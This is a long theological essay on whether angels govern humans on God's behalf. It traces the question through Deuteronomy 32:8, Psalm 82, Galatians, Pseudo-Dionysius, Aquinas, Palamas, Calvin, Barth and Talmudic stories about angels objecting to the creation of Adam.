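Humans other than Christ have a larger part in 1 Corinthians 6. Members of the church at Corinth were suing each other in the city's courts, and Paul thought it shameful that they could find nobody among themselves to settle a dispute. He reminds them that God's people will judge the world, and asks, "Do you not know that we are to judge angels?" If so, he argues, they can surely settle ordinary quarrels. The argument works only if judging angels is a greater matter than judging a lawsuit, and Paul writes as though the Corinthians had already heard that they would judge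 angels.

Paul does not say which angels he means. Other New Testament writers mention angels who sinned and whom God is holding for judgement (2 Peter 2:4, Jude 6), and if Paul means these, humans will help to sentence them. If he means angels in general, "judge" probably has the wider sense of "govern", as it does for the judges who led Israel before the kings. Paul is discussing lawsuits, which favours the sense of a trial. On either reading, he expects humans to exercise authority over minds of higher rank, and he gives no sign that they must first equal the angels in knowledge. Similarly, a jury can try a defendant who is cleverer than any of its members, provided that someone with the authority to appoint it has done so.

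## The view that angels govern humans under God

Paul and the writer of Hebrews expected humans to rise above the angels one day. Many Jews and Christians have held that until then God governs humans partly through angels, with some set over nations and others over individual people. On this view God is the only sovereign, and angels govern under him roughly as governors run provinces for a king. The biblical case begins with a line in Deuteronomy that survives in three forms.

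### The angels of the nations

Deuteronomy 32 is a poem that Moses recites to Israel shortly before his death. In verse 8 he recalls that the Most High divided humanity into nations and fixed their borders "according to the number of" a group whose identity differs between manuscripts.

| Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| "sons of God" | Hebrew fragments from the Dead Sea Scrolls; one early Greek papyrus |
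| "angels of God" | Almost all manuscripts of the Septuagint |
| "sons of Israel" | The Masoretic text, which is the standard Hebrew Bible; the Samaritan, Aramaic and Syriac versions; the Latin Vulgate |

The historian Annette Yoshiko Reed, quoted on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2023), notes that the Greek wording seemed puzzling until Hebrew copies with "sons of God" were found among the scrolls. *The Sons of Israel or God?* (2023), a study on TheTorah.com, points out that the Greek translators of Job also wrote "angels of God" where the Hebrew has "sons of God". The translators of Deuteronomy were probably interpreting the same phrase.

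Most scholars now think that "sons of God" came first. According to the Biblical Archaeology Society, Ronald Hendel argues that later scribes changed the phrase because they found it too polytheistic. If the oldest Hebrew was *bene El*, another way of writing "sons of God", a scribe needed to add only three letters to get *bene Yisrael*, "sons of Israel". It is hard to see why anyone would make the opposite change.

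Logos' *'Sons of Israel' or 'Sons of God' in Deuteronomy 32:8?* adds that Israel did not yet exist when God divided the nations at Babel. This argument is weaker, because God could have planned the borders with a future people in mind. The number of nations fits both readings. Genesis 10 lists seventy by the traditional count, which matches the seventy members of Jacob's family who went down to Egypt and so suits "sons of Israel". But a poem from Ugarit, a Canaanite city of the second millennium BCE, gives the goddess Athirat seventy sons, which suits "sons of God".

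Even with the reading "sons of God", verse 8 refers only to their number. The idea that these beings rule the nations comes from verse 9, where Moses says that the LORD's portion is his people, Israel. If Israel is God's share, the other nations seem to belong to someone else. Moses implies something similar in Deuteronomy 4:19–20, where he warns Israel against worshipping the sun, moon and stars, which God has allotted to all the other peoples.

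Some scholars suspect that the poem draws on an older story in which the high god El gave each of his sons a nation, and YHWH received Israel. In Deuteronomy as it stands, the Most High and the LORD are the same God, and the other beings are his subordinates. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology describes most Old Testament angels as "recycled" pagan gods, whom the biblical writers reduced to servants with particular missions, such as watching over a nation. If so, the idea of angels who watch over nations developed from an earlier idea of gods who ruled them.

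Two Jewish writers of the second century BCE held that angels govern the other nations while God rules Israel directly, and both considered this a privilege for Israel. In Sirach 17:17, God appoints a ruler for every nation, but Israel is the Lord's own portion. "Ruler" could mean a human king, but Israel had kings too, so the exception makes more sense if the rulers are angels. In Jubilees 15:31–32, God sets spirits over all the nations but appoints no angel or spirit over Israel, because he alone is its ruler. The writer adds that the spirits lead the nations astray, and many translators take this to be God's purpose in appointing them. Jubilees is therefore good evidence that Jews believed in government by angels, but not that they thought well of it.

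In the book of Daniel, by contrast, Israel has an angel of its own. In chapter 10 a heavenly messenger, whom readers usually identify as Gabriel, tells Daniel that the prince of the kingdom of Persia held him up for three weeks, until Michael, "one of the chief princes", came to help. The messenger must now go back to fight the prince of Persia, and then the prince of Greece will come. These princes can hardly be human kings, since no human king could delay an angel. The messenger calls Michael "your prince", and in 12:1 Michael protects Daniel's people. Anyone who wants a single doctrine from these texts has to explain how Israel can have an angel and also belong to God alone.

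### Heavenly rulers on trial

In Psalm 82, God stands in the divine council and accuses rulers of this kind, the "gods", of judging unjustly and favouring the wicked when they should have defended the poor and the orphan. The Hebrew word is *elohim*, which Psalm 8 also uses for the beings just above humans. The gods walk about in darkness, without understanding, while the foundations of the earth shake. God then sentences them to die like mortals, though they are gods and sons of the Most High. The psalmist ends by asking God to judge the earth himself, since all the nations belong to him.

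The psalmist probably meant these "gods" to be the heavenly beings whom God had set over the nations. He uses the title "Most High" and a Hebrew verb for inheriting, both of which occur in Deuteronomy 32:8, and the council resembles the one in Job. The threat of dying like mortals would also hardly frighten human judges, who were mortal already. Many Jewish and Christian readers have nonetheless taken the "gods" to be human judges. In John 10:34–35 Jesus quotes the line "you are gods" and applies it to those "to whom the word of God came", which sounds like a description of people.

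Defenders of angelic government can cite this psalm, although it describes heavenly beings who ruled badly. God's complaint makes sense only if they held an office with duties. God objects to how they ruled, and never says that heavenly beings should not rule humans. In later stories, by contrast, commissioned angels enslave the people in their care, and some writers condemn the whole arrangement as usurpation.

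The psalm also shows how little the rulers' office protects the people under it. These rulers outrank everyone they have wronged, yet they lack understanding, and only God can remove them. The psalmist has to ask God to do it, and also asks him to take over the nations himself. That would end the division of the world in Deuteronomy 32, for the just rulers as well as the unjust ones.

### Guardians until the heir comes of age

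Paul gives a reason why God might put humans under others for a time. He wrote to the Galatians, who were mostly Gentile Christians, because other missionaries were urging them to keep the law of Moses. Paul answers that God made his promise to Abraham 430 years before the law, and added the law only until Abraham's promised descendant should come (3:17–19). He also says the law came "through angels by a mediator", presumably Moses. Exodus does not mention angels handing over the law at Sinai, but the Greek version of Deuteronomy 33:2 places angels beside God there, and in Acts 7:53 Stephen, the first Christian martyr, also connects them with the giving of the law.

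Paul compares the law to a *paidagogos*, a household slave who took a boy to school and kept him in order (3:24). He then compares God's people to an heir who owns the whole estate. While the heir is a child, he is no better off than a slave, because he is under guardians and trustees until the date his father has set (4:1–2). Paul says the heirs have now come of age because God has sent his Son.

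In these comparisons, having authority over someone does not require higher status. The slave can order the boy to sit still, although the boy is his social superior and may one day own him. The guardians have real power over the heir, but the father grants it and chooses the date it ends. Angels, unlike the slave, have greater natural powers than those in their charge, but Paul gives no sign that this would entitle them to govern for longer.

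It is less certain that Paul thinks of angels as guardians at all. He says that "we", as children, were slaves to the *stoicheia* of the world (4:3). The word can mean physical elements such as earth and fire, the first principles of a subject, or spirits that control the elements or the stars. Paul then reminds the Galatians that they once served "beings that by nature are not gods", and asks how they can go back to the weak and beggarly *stoicheia* (4:8–9). This sounds more like spirits than first principles. The special days, months and seasons they have begun to observe (4:10) would also suit spirits connected with the stars. But pagans worshipped the elements too, so Paul could mean either the elements or spirits.

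Paul says explicitly only that angels delivered the law, but because he treats the law as a guardian, it is reasonable to infer that they shared in the guardianship. If so, being under angels was part of humanity's upbringing, as it is on the usual reading of Hebrews 2. But Paul thinks this stage is over for Christians, and he fears he has wasted his work on Galatians who want to return to it (4:11). Christians who believed that angels still govern humans needed another reason, and many found one in Pseudo-Dionysius.

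### Dionysius on hierarchy

Dionysius begins *The Celestial Hierarchy* with light that goes out from God to many creatures and leads them back up to him. In chapter 3, he defines a hierarchy as a sacred order, a kind of knowledge, and an activity, which together make its members as much like God as each can be. Members are ranked, and each knows God as fully as its rank allows. In their shared activity, higher members purify lower ones by freeing them from ignorance, illuminate them with knowledge from God, and so bring them to perfection.

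Dionysius arranges his nine orders of angels in three groups of three. The last group, made up of principalities, archangels and plain angels, is closest to humans, and the clergy of the church continue the chain below it. The Greek word *hierarchia* joins "sacred" to a word meaning "rule" or "source", so for Dionysius, to rule is to be the source from which others receive something. In chapter 9 (translated at the online library CCEL), he says that the lowest group presides over human hierarchies so that people may turn to God and be united with him in due order. As evidence he cites Michael's care for the Jews and the Greek wording of Deuteronomy 32:8.

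Dionysius then explains how Israel can belong both to Michael and to God. In the translation on the website eCatholic2000, he denies that God shared out the government of humanity with angels and received Israel by lot. He says that one providence put every people, including Israel, under its own angel, and that Israel became the Lord's portion because it turned to the true God when almost no other people did. The other nations also had good angels, and Dionysius blames the nations themselves for worshipping idols. He points out that Melchizedek was a priest of the Most High although he did not come from Israel, and that Pharaoh and the king of Babylon learned of God's rule in visions from the angels of Egypt and Babylon.

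This reconciles Deuteronomy with Daniel, but it contradicts Jubilees, where Israel has no angel over it. It also fits badly with the rest of Deuteronomy, where Moses says that God chose Israel and tells the people that their own righteousness had nothing to do with their success (9:4–6). Dionysius still improves on Jubilees in one respect, because his angels exist to lead the nations back to God, whereas the spirits in Jubilees lead them away.

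### Aquinas on why God governs through others

Dionysius describes a chain of rulers but says less about why God should need one. Aquinas, in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, tries to prove that such a chain makes sense. His argument depends on distinguishing planning from execution. God plans everything, down to the smallest detail, without advice from any creature. But he carries out much of the plan through creatures, with the higher ones acting on the lower.

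The obvious objection is that God does not need help. A king appoints ministers because he cannot be in every town at once, but God can. Part of Aquinas's reply is that having many ministers suits a ruler's dignity, but this is not very persuasive when the ruler could do without them. His better argument is that some creatures have received more than others, and a good order lets them share it. If God did everything alone, some creatures would still be better than others, but none would cause any good in another. Similarly, a teacher could answer every question herself, but the class gains something when older pupils help younger ones.

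Aquinas then argues that the creatures who carry out the plan must be minds. Government requires the knowledge to put things in order and the power to act, and only creatures with intellect have both. He compares this to the crafts, where navigation directs shipbuilding because the navigator knows what the ship is for. A tool cannot direct anything, since it does not know the plan.

Higher minds direct lower ones because they have more general ideas and receive God's wisdom more fully. In chapter 80 Aquinas says that the highest angels learn the order of providence from God in full detail, while humans learn only its most general outlines. Humans are like a student who has learned the principles of a subject and depends on a teacher for the particulars. They can learn more for themselves, but they need help from higher spirits to learn everything that matters to them.

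Some of these arguments show only that higher minds are able to rule. To show that angels are also appointed to rule, Aquinas relies on a premise in chapter 78, that God gives every power together with a direction to use it for the good it can produce. The angels' appointment therefore comes from God. Whether superior intellect alone could give anyone a right to rule is a separate question.

Among the angels, Aquinas assigns human affairs to the three lowest orders:

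- Principalities look after the common good of a state or people. They arrange kingdoms, transfer power from one people to another and instruct human rulers in how to govern.
- Archangels bring messages that concern many people, as Gabriel did when he announced the birth of Christ.
- Plain angels look after the good of one person at a time.

The highest orders contemplate the plan in God, and the middle ones turn it into general commands and set general causes to work. Aquinas admits that his authorities disagree about the details. Pope Gregory the Great ranks the principalities higher than Dionysius does and puts them in charge of other good spirits. Gregory can cite the order of names in Colossians, and Dionysius the order in Ephesians. Aquinas considers the difference slight, but it suggests that this part of the scheme rests on very little in the Bible, since each arrangement fits one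 of its lists.

In a note to CCEL's *That Intelligent Creatures are the Medium through which other Creatures are governed*, its Jesuit translator, Joseph Rickaby, complains that Aquinas modelled nature and providence on feudalism. But the rule of reaching the lowest things through intermediate ones is far older than feudal Europe. *Providence and Hierarchy in Thomas Aquinas* traces it to Iamblichus, a pagan Platonist of around 300 CE. Aquinas therefore did not need feudalism as a source for the rule, though feudal society may have made it seem natural to his readers.

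Aquinas thinks God usually governs humans through angels but can suspend this practice whenever he likes. *The Mission Of The Angels*, question 112 of his *Summa Theologiae*, includes cases in which God does so, such as the raising of Lazarus. Aquinas also thinks God can reveal things to people without any angel.

### What an angel can do to a human

In *How Human Things are reduced to Higher Causes*, Aquinas says that God directs our choices himself, our understanding through angels, and bodily matters through angels and the heavenly bodies. In questions 110 to 113 of the *Summa Theologiae*, he describes what angels can do in this role.

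He begins in *Question 110. How angels act on bodies* by arguing that an angel can move bodies but cannot turn one kind of thing into another by an act of will. To transform something, it has to bring natural causes together, as a cook controls a fire to make a dish that fire alone would not produce. An angel cannot work miracles either. Someone who throws a stone upwards makes it move against its own nature, but this is not a miracle, because the thrower is also part of nature. In the same way, an angel's feats, even when they astonish us, stay within the order of created things, which only God can override.

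*Question 111. The action of the angels on man* describes two ways an angel helps a person to understand. The angel strengthens the person's intellect, so that he can draw more from what he already knows. It also presents truths as images, because humans cannot take in a general truth without picturing something. The person knows what he has understood but may not know that an angel helped him, just as someone can understand a truth without knowing what an intellect is.

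Angels produce these images through the body. In Aquinas's physiology, fluids and fine "spirits" carry impressions left by the senses, and an angel can move them as it moves any other matter. This is how he explains Joseph's dreams in Matthew's gospel. Because angels work this way, they can rearrange what a person has perceived, but they cannot make someone born blind imagine colour. They can also affect the senses, either by placing something in front of a person or by disturbing the body from inside, as illness can make everything taste bitter. He gives the example of the angels at Sodom, who struck the men at Lot's door with blindness.

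Only God can move the will from within, because God gives it its inclination towards the good. An angel can influence the will only from outside, such as by persuading a person that something is good, as another human can. It can also stir up anger or desire, which pull on the will, but the person remains free to resist them.

Aquinas thinks that this keeps human freedom safe. It protects a person from being forced into a choice, but less well from being misled, since he may choose freely because of something an angel has made him see. Aquinas considers whether a good angel could deceive someone by sending an image without explaining it. He answers that any mistake comes from a defect in the person's understanding, and that Christ too told parables without explaining them to everyone. This clears the angel of lying, but the person is still mistaken. Aquinas also says that good and bad angels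 have the same natural power over the imagination, so human safety depends heavily on which kind of angel is at work.

### Guardian angels

Angels govern ordinary people most directly as guardians. In *Question 113. The guardianship of the good angels*, Aquinas argues that even adults need a guardian angel, whose judgement and affections are steadier than their own. Passions weaken people's attachment to what is good, and people who know the general rules often apply them badly to particular cases. Aquinas is answering the question's opening objection, which holds that children and the sick need guardians but adults can look after themselves because they have free will and know right from wrong.

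Aquinas thinks that each person has his own angel. God may put one angel in charge of a whole species of animal, because individual animals die and only the species lasts. A human soul lasts forever, so God cares for each person as he cares for a species. The angel begins guarding the person at birth, and until then the mother's angel probably guards the child as well. Unbelievers have guardians too, and so will the Antichrist, whose angel will keep him from doing all the harm he would like. Even Adam needed a guardian before he sinned, because although he had no disordered passions, demons could still attack him from outside, and they did.

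A guardian angel never abandons anyone completely, but it may allow trouble or even sin when God's judgement permits it. If the person is damned in the end, Aquinas blames the person for resisting the angel's promptings. The angel does not grieve, and Aquinas explains why by comparing it to a sailor who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The sailor would not normally choose to lose his cargo, but he does in the circumstances. Likewise, the angel does not want anyone to sin or suffer, but it wants God's justice done, and God's justice permits these things. The comparison reconciles the angel's happiness with the person's loss, but it makes the angel a strange guardian, since most of us would think less of a nurse who felt no sorrow at a patient's death, even if she had done nothing wrong.

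Guardians of nations can also come into conflict, and Aquinas returns to the prince of Persia to explain how. Jerome, the fourth-century biblical scholar, identified this prince as an angel who opposed the release of the Jewish exiles. Aquinas suggests that the prince could oppose it because a demon had led some of the exiles into sin, which hindered Daniel's prayer. Gregory thought that the prince was a good angel. Aquinas explains that good angels could oppose each other because two peoples may have conflicting merits, and the angels do not know which people God will favour until he reveals it. Each angel puts a case to God, and all of them want whatever he decides.

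Gregory's explanation is attractive because it allows competing nations to all have good governors, but it does not fit Daniel very well. The messenger says that he is going back to *fight* the prince of Persia, which is a strong word for a disagreement between good angels waiting for God's instructions.

### Authority or ministry?

This leaves open whether angels have authority over humans, in the sense of a right to their obedience. Aquinas calls what angels do ministry. In question 112, *The Mission Of The Angels*, he defines a minister as an intelligent instrument, set to work by someone else and for someone else's purpose. Angels act by God's authority and for God's ends. Aquinas considers the objection that angels cannot minister to humans, because service is for inferiors and angels are greater than we are. He replies that they serve God first and us second.

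Angels can serve God and still have authority over humans, because a servant of one person can have a right to give orders to another. A driver must stop when a police officer holds up a hand, although the officer's power comes entirely from the law. The clearest biblical example is Exodus 23:20–21, where God promises to send an angel ahead of Israel and warns the people to obey it, because his name is in it. In Luke 1, Gabriel makes the priest Zechariah unable to speak because he doubted the angel's message. In both passages the angel speaks with authority that comes from God, and people who disobey or doubt the angel are at fault.

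Guardian angels do not usually work like this. Most people never hear a command from one and could not tell its promptings from their own thoughts, and a person cannot owe obedience to an order he cannot recognise. Aquinas comes close to calling such influence rule when he says that a man who gives counsel in a sense governs the man who takes it. But an adviser governs only while the other person agrees with him. Aquinas does regard a guardian as a superior. He says that Christ had angels to minister to him but no guardian, because a guardian would have been above him.

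The angels of the nations have more power than any adviser, since they can help one kingdom rise and another fall. But they too work mainly by arranging events and instructing rulers, and a people can live under such an angel without ever hearing from it. It is fair to call this "government" in the sense that a pilot governs a ship, but the angels give the people no commands to obey.

Aquinas also holds that God chooses which angel fills each office. He agrees with Origen, the third-century theologian, that different angels preside over animals and plants, but he says in question 110 that even the least angel has more than enough power for either task. Nothing in an angel's nature suits it to one post over another. On this account, a higher mind has authority over a particular person or nation because God assigned it, even if its rank also fits it for the work.

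Aquinas holds that a guardian angel guards a person only until the end of life, which he compares to a dangerous road where travellers need an escort. A person who reaches heaven instead has "an angel to reign with him".

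## The Christian view that angels serve and humans are raised above them

A guardian angel's position over a person is only temporary if the angel ends up reigning beside that person. Many Christian writers base their teaching about angels on this reversal. They accept that angels have greater powers than humans but hold that greater powers oblige a creature to serve and give it no claim to rule. Their model is Jesus, who tells his disciples in Luke 22 that the kings of the nations lord it over their subjects, but the greatest disciple must behave like the youngest. He asks who is greater, the person at table or the person who serves, and says that he is among them as one who serves.

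Aquinas explains in *The Mission Of The Angels* why an angel loses nothing by serving someone of lower rank. Any human or angel who clings to God becomes one spirit with him and in that respect stands above every creature. An angel can therefore treat a holy person as its superior, just as Paul tells the Philippians to regard others as better than themselves. But the angel clings to God too, so the person has the same reason to defer to the angel, and Aquinas's explanation of why service is honourable doesn't settle which of them should give orders.

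### Angels who refuse worship

In the book of Revelation, a Christian prophet named John twice falls at the feet of the angel who has been showing him visions (19:10 and 22:8–9). Each time the angel tells him to stop, calls itself a "fellow servant" of John and the other believers, and tells him to worship God.

The angel refuses John's worship because they both serve the same master. It does not claim to be as weak as John, and angels elsewhere in Revelation hold back the winds and light up the earth with their splendour. Sharing a master rules out worship but not every kind of authority, since one servant may still have a right to command another. The angel itself gives John an order, though only to worship God instead.

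Colossians 2:18 warns readers against people who insist on self-abasement and "worship of angels". The Greek could mean worship that humans offer to angels, or the worship that angels offer to God, which some visionaries claimed to have joined. On either reading, the letter criticizes these people for losing hold of Christ (2:19), whom it calls the head of every ruler and authority (2:10). So even on the second reading, Christians do not need special access to angels to reach God.

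According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, early Christians distrusted the worship of angels because it looked like a return to many gods. Augustine and others still allowed people to honour angels and pray to them, provided that they kept *latria*, the worship expressed in sacrifice, for God alone. Augustine also says in *City of God* that the good angels claim no worship for themselves. His rule is less clear about prayer than about sacrifice, since someone who prays to an angel every day may come to depend on it much as he would on a god. Protestants later rejected such prayers.

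### God became human

The incarnation, the doctrine that God became human in Jesus, gives Christians their main reason for expecting humans to rise. God did not become an angel, and Hebrews 2:16 says that Jesus came to help Abraham's descendants instead. This could simply show that humans needed more help, but Christians also believe that Jesus is still human, which is a stronger reason. Gregory Palamas (c. 1296–1357), a Greek monk who became archbishop of Thessalonica, writes in *Capita 150* (*One Hundred and Fifty Chapters*) that God has enthroned "our nature" above every principality and power. He adds that this would not have happened if humans had never become mortal, so God used their fall to raise them higher.

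The Reformer John Calvin (1509–1564), commenting on *Hebrews 1:10-14*, says that Christ will always be the head of humans and angels. If so, the angels already obey someone who shares human nature, but it doesn't follow that they will ever rank below other humans. Theologians needed a further argument to show that, and many began with the angels who fell from heaven.

### Filling the places of the fallen angels

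In *The Enchiridion*, a handbook of doctrine from about 421, Augustine describes a Church made up of the holy angels and of humans who wander on earth as strangers until the two unite. In the chapter *The Replacement of the Fallen Angels By Elect Men*, he explains how humans come to have places in heaven. Some angels rebelled and lost their places for ever. The rest stayed loyal and inherited no guilt from the rebels, because angels do not descend from a first angel. All humans fell with the one man from whom they descend, but God decided to restore some of them to fill the places the rebel angels had lost.

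Augustine's evidence is Luke 20:36, where Jesus says that those who rise from the dead are equal to the angels. Augustine says the heavenly city will have its full number of citizens and perhaps more. Later in the book he says that God has taught the holy angels how many humans will join them.

Anselm (1033–1109), archbishop of Canterbury, tried to prove that humans must take the places of the fallen angels. He wrote *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") as a dialogue with a monk, Boso, who has to coax him into discussing the subject because both regard it as a digression. The proof begins in chapter 16 of the first book. Anselm argues that God must have known the best number of rational creatures to enjoy his presence. The fallen angels must have belonged to that number, because any surplus angels would have been bound to fall, which Anselm thinks absurd. Others must therefore replace them,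 and only humans are available.

Boso asks why God could not restore the fallen angels or create new ones. Anselm answers the first suggestion only by saying that Boso will understand when he sees how hard it was to restore humans. He rejects the second because new angels ought to match what the old ones would have been if they had stayed loyal. The old angels would have stayed loyal without ever seeing sin punished, while new angels would always be aware of the rebels' punishment, so their loyalty would deserve less praise. But humans also know about the devil's punishment, and Anselm needs to explain why that knowledge would disqualify a new angel and not a human.

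The theory could also reduce humans to mere replacements. If God created them only to fill the gaps left by fallen angels, none would have reached heaven had the angels remained loyal. Every saved person would then owe his happiness to an angel's fall and have a reason to be glad of it, which Anselm thinks impossible in heaven. He concludes that God will save more humans than there were fallen angels, so nobody will know whether he is filling a gap or taking a place that God always meant for a human. But some of the saved will still be there because an angel fell, even if they cannot tell who they are.

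Anselm's better argument depends on kinds of creature instead of numbers. If a complete creation needs its various natures, human nature either belongs in it or is superfluous, and he would not call even the smallest reptile's nature superfluous. He concludes that God made humans for their own sake, and that they would have had a place in heaven even if no angel had fallen. Teachers at Laon, in northern France, soon debated how this fitted with the idea that humans replace the fallen angels. *Cur homo* (Novotný 2014) gives a history of the whole controversy.

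Boso's last difficulty is Deuteronomy 32:8, which some readers took to mean that God will save as many humans as there are good angels. Anselm knows two versions of the verse, one with "angels of God" and one with "children of Israel", and he finds several ways to fit each to his theory. He admits that the Bible does not settle the matter and offers his view only as an opinion. He was right to be cautious, because in Luke 20:36 Jesus promises equality with the angels without mentioning places left by the fallen ones.

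Neither Augustine nor Anselm claims in these chapters that humans will rank above the good angels. Anselm says the saved will rise above the state from which the devil fell. But the good angels also rose when they persevered, and he expects humans to be their equals.

### Joining the orders of angels

Aquinas explains this equality by distinguishing nature from grace, God's free gift. In *Whether men are taken up into the angelic orders*, he says that a human can never become an angel, because their natures will always differ. But grace completes what nature begins, and through it humans can reach a glory equal to that of angels in any of the nine orders. Some theologians had reserved this for virgins or the perfect and put everyone else who was saved into a separate order. Aquinas rejects this because Augustine had said that humans and angels would form a single society.

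In Aquinas's account, angels receive grace in proportion to their natural gifts, so an angel of the lowest order can never rise to a higher one. Humans do not, so their lower nature does not limit how high they can rise. A shepherd could therefore end up among the seraphim, with greater glory and closeness to God than the angel who guarded her, though her natural intellect would still be much weaker. Aquinas does not draw attention to this, but it is the closest his account comes to placing humans above angels.

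### Who is more like God?

Genesis 1 says that God made humans in his image, but does not say this about angels. If angels bear the image less fully than humans, or not at all, humans may have a dignity that does not depend on grace. Aquinas and Palamas compare humans with angels and reach different conclusions.

In *Whether the angels are more to the image of God than man*, Aquinas argues that the image lies chiefly in having an intellect, so angels, who have the better intellect, bear it more fully. Augustine had said that nothing is closer to God than the human mind. Aquinas takes this to mean that minds as a class are closest to God, though some minds are closer than others, just as fire is the finest of bodies but one kind of fire can be finer than another.

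Aquinas grants that humans resemble God more closely than angels do in certain respects. One human comes from another, as God the Son comes from God the Father. The whole soul is present in every part of the body, as God is present everywhere in the world. But he does not think these resemblances amount to the image of God by themselves, because animals would then have it too.

Palamas starts from the same facts about the soul and body but gives them far more weight. He finds a reflection of the Trinity in every created mind, angelic or human, because each has an inner word and a love that joins the mind to its word. In humans, this love also gives life to a body and binds the soul to it so closely that only serious illness or injury can separate them. Palamas concludes that humans are more fully in God's image than angels, since God also gives life to what he has made.

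Palamas also argues that God gave humans lordship over the earth because they have a capacity to govern. A human mind has to govern something lower than itself, including its own appetites and senses, whereas angels have no body for their minds to govern. He adds that only humans combine intellect and reason with sense perception. This combination makes farming, building and the sciences possible, along with speech and writing, which turn an invisible thought into something others can hear or see. Writing gives humans a faint idea of how God's Word could become visible in the flesh, an event in which he says angels have no part.

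Chouliaras argues in *The Image of God, the Spiritual Senses, and the Human Body* that all of Palamas's reasons for ranking humans above angels in the image of God come from the human body. Aquinas, by contrast, attributes the power of an angel's mind to its lack of a body.

Palamas can also answer the point about animals. An animal's soul gives life to its body, but Palamas values an *intellect* that gives life, which neither animals nor angels have. Aquinas's objection shows that bodily life is not enough for the image, but it does not show that bodily life adds nothing once an intellect is present. Aquinas could still reply that angels have so much more intellect that they are more like God overall. The two would then disagree about how much each resemblance counts, and neither has a way to measure that.

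The biblical text slightly favours Palamas. Dorobantu (2022) explains in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many modern interpreters think the image of God in Genesis means representing God by ruling the earth, as ancient kings were said to be images of their gods. Genesis gives that task to humans, even though angels may be more intelligent. Palamas's argument from self-control is less convincing, because many people who control their appetites well would be unable to govern anything else.

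Palamas thinks humans are the fuller image of God, but he admits that the good angels are still far ahead of us in likeness to God, which depends on receiving God's light. He holds that humans kept the image when they sinned but lost the likeness. His view of the image therefore doesn't commit him to trusting present human judgement over an angel's.

Palamas says that God made angels to serve him and to be ruled, and did not appoint them to rule the creatures below them unless he sends them. He accepts that the good angels watch over the earth, but says they were assigned this task only after humans had fallen and lost part of their rank. Aquinas, by contrast, would have given even the sinless Adam a guardian.

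### Calvin and Barth

Calvin had little patience with such comparisons. In *Calvin's View Of Angels*, Selderhuis calls Calvin's teaching on angels unspectacular, because Calvin stayed close to the Bible and warned against idle curiosity. In book 1, chapter 14 of the *Institutes*, Calvin complains that Dionysius describes heaven as if he had come down from it and were reporting what he saw, whereas Paul, who had been caught up there, said he could not speak of it.

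Calvin accepts that angels have work to do on earth. The Aquila Report's *Illustrious and Noble Examples of God's Sovereign Care* quotes his definition of them as heavenly spirits whose service God uses to carry out his decrees. He concludes from the Book of Daniel that some have charge of kingdoms and provinces. But he is unsure whether each believer has a particular guardian, and thinks it enough to know that all the angels watch over the Church.

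Aquinas thought that God shares the work of government so that higher creatures can do good to lower ones, whereas Calvin says that God uses angels to reassure frightened people. God's promise of protection ought to be enough for them, he thinks, but they find it easier to trust when they hear that an army surrounds them. Calvin's example is Elisha's servant, who panicked at the sight of enemy troops until God let him see horses and chariots of fire on the hills. Calvin therefore presents God's use of angels as an allowance for human weakness rather than an honour that angels have earned by their abilities.

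Wilkerson (2009) quotes Calvin's conclusion that we should think of angels as God's "hands that are moved to no work without his direction". In Calvin's view, angels lead us away from God if they do not lead us straight to him. A hand has no authority of its own, so if angels are like hands, their powers do not give them any either. The comparison fits less well with Calvin's belief that some angels rebelled, because a hand cannot rebel.

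Karl Barth (1886–1968), the Swiss Reformed theologian, went further in section 51 of his *Church Dogmatics* (volume III/3). He criticised Dionysius and Aquinas for building a philosophy of angels when the Bible mentions them only in connection with what God is doing. In Barth's account, angels are pure witnesses with no history or aims of their own. They never act independently, and an angel that drew attention to itself would not be a true angel.

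Barth accepted the consequence that angels like these cannot rebel. He denied that the devil had ever been an angel, and so rejected the story of the angels' fall that Augustine and Anselm had taken for granted. This makes his position more consistent than Calvin's, but it also changes why angels do not rule. In Luke 22 Jesus tells people who might have dominated others to serve them instead, whereas Barth's angels have no such choice. His account gives good reason not to treat an angel as a second lord, but little guidance about a superior creature with purposes of its own.

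### Does elevation change anything now?

A defender of angelic government could accept nearly everything in this section. Humans may one day share the angels' glory, but for now they remain weaker by nature and still need guidance. Aquinas takes this position in *Whether men are taken up into the angelic orders*, where he argues that angels ordinarily administer human affairs because they stand between humans and God in the order of nature. The saints in heaven normally do not, even if grace has raised them to the angels' level of glory, because they still have the same nature as people on earth.

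This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that the promise of elevation has already ended angelic guidance. The heir in Galatians owns the whole estate and still has to obey his guardians. But Aquinas also allows that some saints, by special permission, work miracles or restrain demons, which are normally tasks for angels. These saints are still human by nature, so the work cannot strictly require an angel's nature. The Christian belief that a human being now rules the angels is a much larger exception.

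The promise also affects how people should treat guidance in the meantime. Palamas says that no creature is fit to counsel humans who keep their proper place, and that such humans should resolutely accept God alone as their counsellor. Good angels serve God's plans for humans, so a person who follows their advice is following God. Paul goes further in Galatians 1:8, saying that even if an angel from heaven brought a different gospel, the Galatians should hold the angel accursed. They can compare the angel's message with the one Paul already preached to them, so he does not expect them to out-argue the angel.

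## Jewish teaching on angels and the limits of their authority

Paul expected Christians to reject an angel who contradicted the gospel. The rabbis had a similar confidence in the Torah, and they told a story about how humans received it when the angels wanted to keep it. The rabbis' discussions fill two Talmuds. The Jerusalem Talmud took shape around 400 CE and the longer Babylonian Talmud a century or more later. Both mix legal argument with stories, and midrash, the rabbis' interpretation of the Bible, contains many more stories. The rabbis never worked these into a system. They contradict one another freely, and they often tell a story only to explain an odd word in a verse. But in their stories about angels and humans, the angels tend to question the place God has given to humans, and God sides with the humans.

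### The angels object to Adam

In tractate Sanhedrin (38b) of the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rab Judah repeats his teacher Rab's story about the words "Let us make man in our image". God creates a company of angels and asks whether they want him to make a human. They ask what this creature will do, and God tells them. They reply with the question from Psalm 8, "What is man that thou art mindful of him?" God puts out his little finger and burns them up. A second company gives the same answer and dies the same way. The third observes that objecting did the others no good, and tells God to do what he likes with his own world.

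Later, when the generations of the Flood and the tower of Babel turn out badly, the angels ask God whether the first company was right. God answers with a line from Isaiah about carrying his people into old age, which Rab takes to mean that he will put up with humans whatever they do. He does not say that the first angels were mistaken. They had judged human conduct correctly, but that gave them no say in whether humans should exist. The third company, however, had agreed to the creation of humans without being persuaded, after God destroyed the first two companies for objecting.

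On the same page, Rabbi Johanan says that God does nothing without consulting his heavenly court. He is answering heretics who took the plural in "Let us make" as evidence of several gods. The plural shows that God consulted the angels, but the verb for God's creating in the next verse is singular, which shows that he acted alone.

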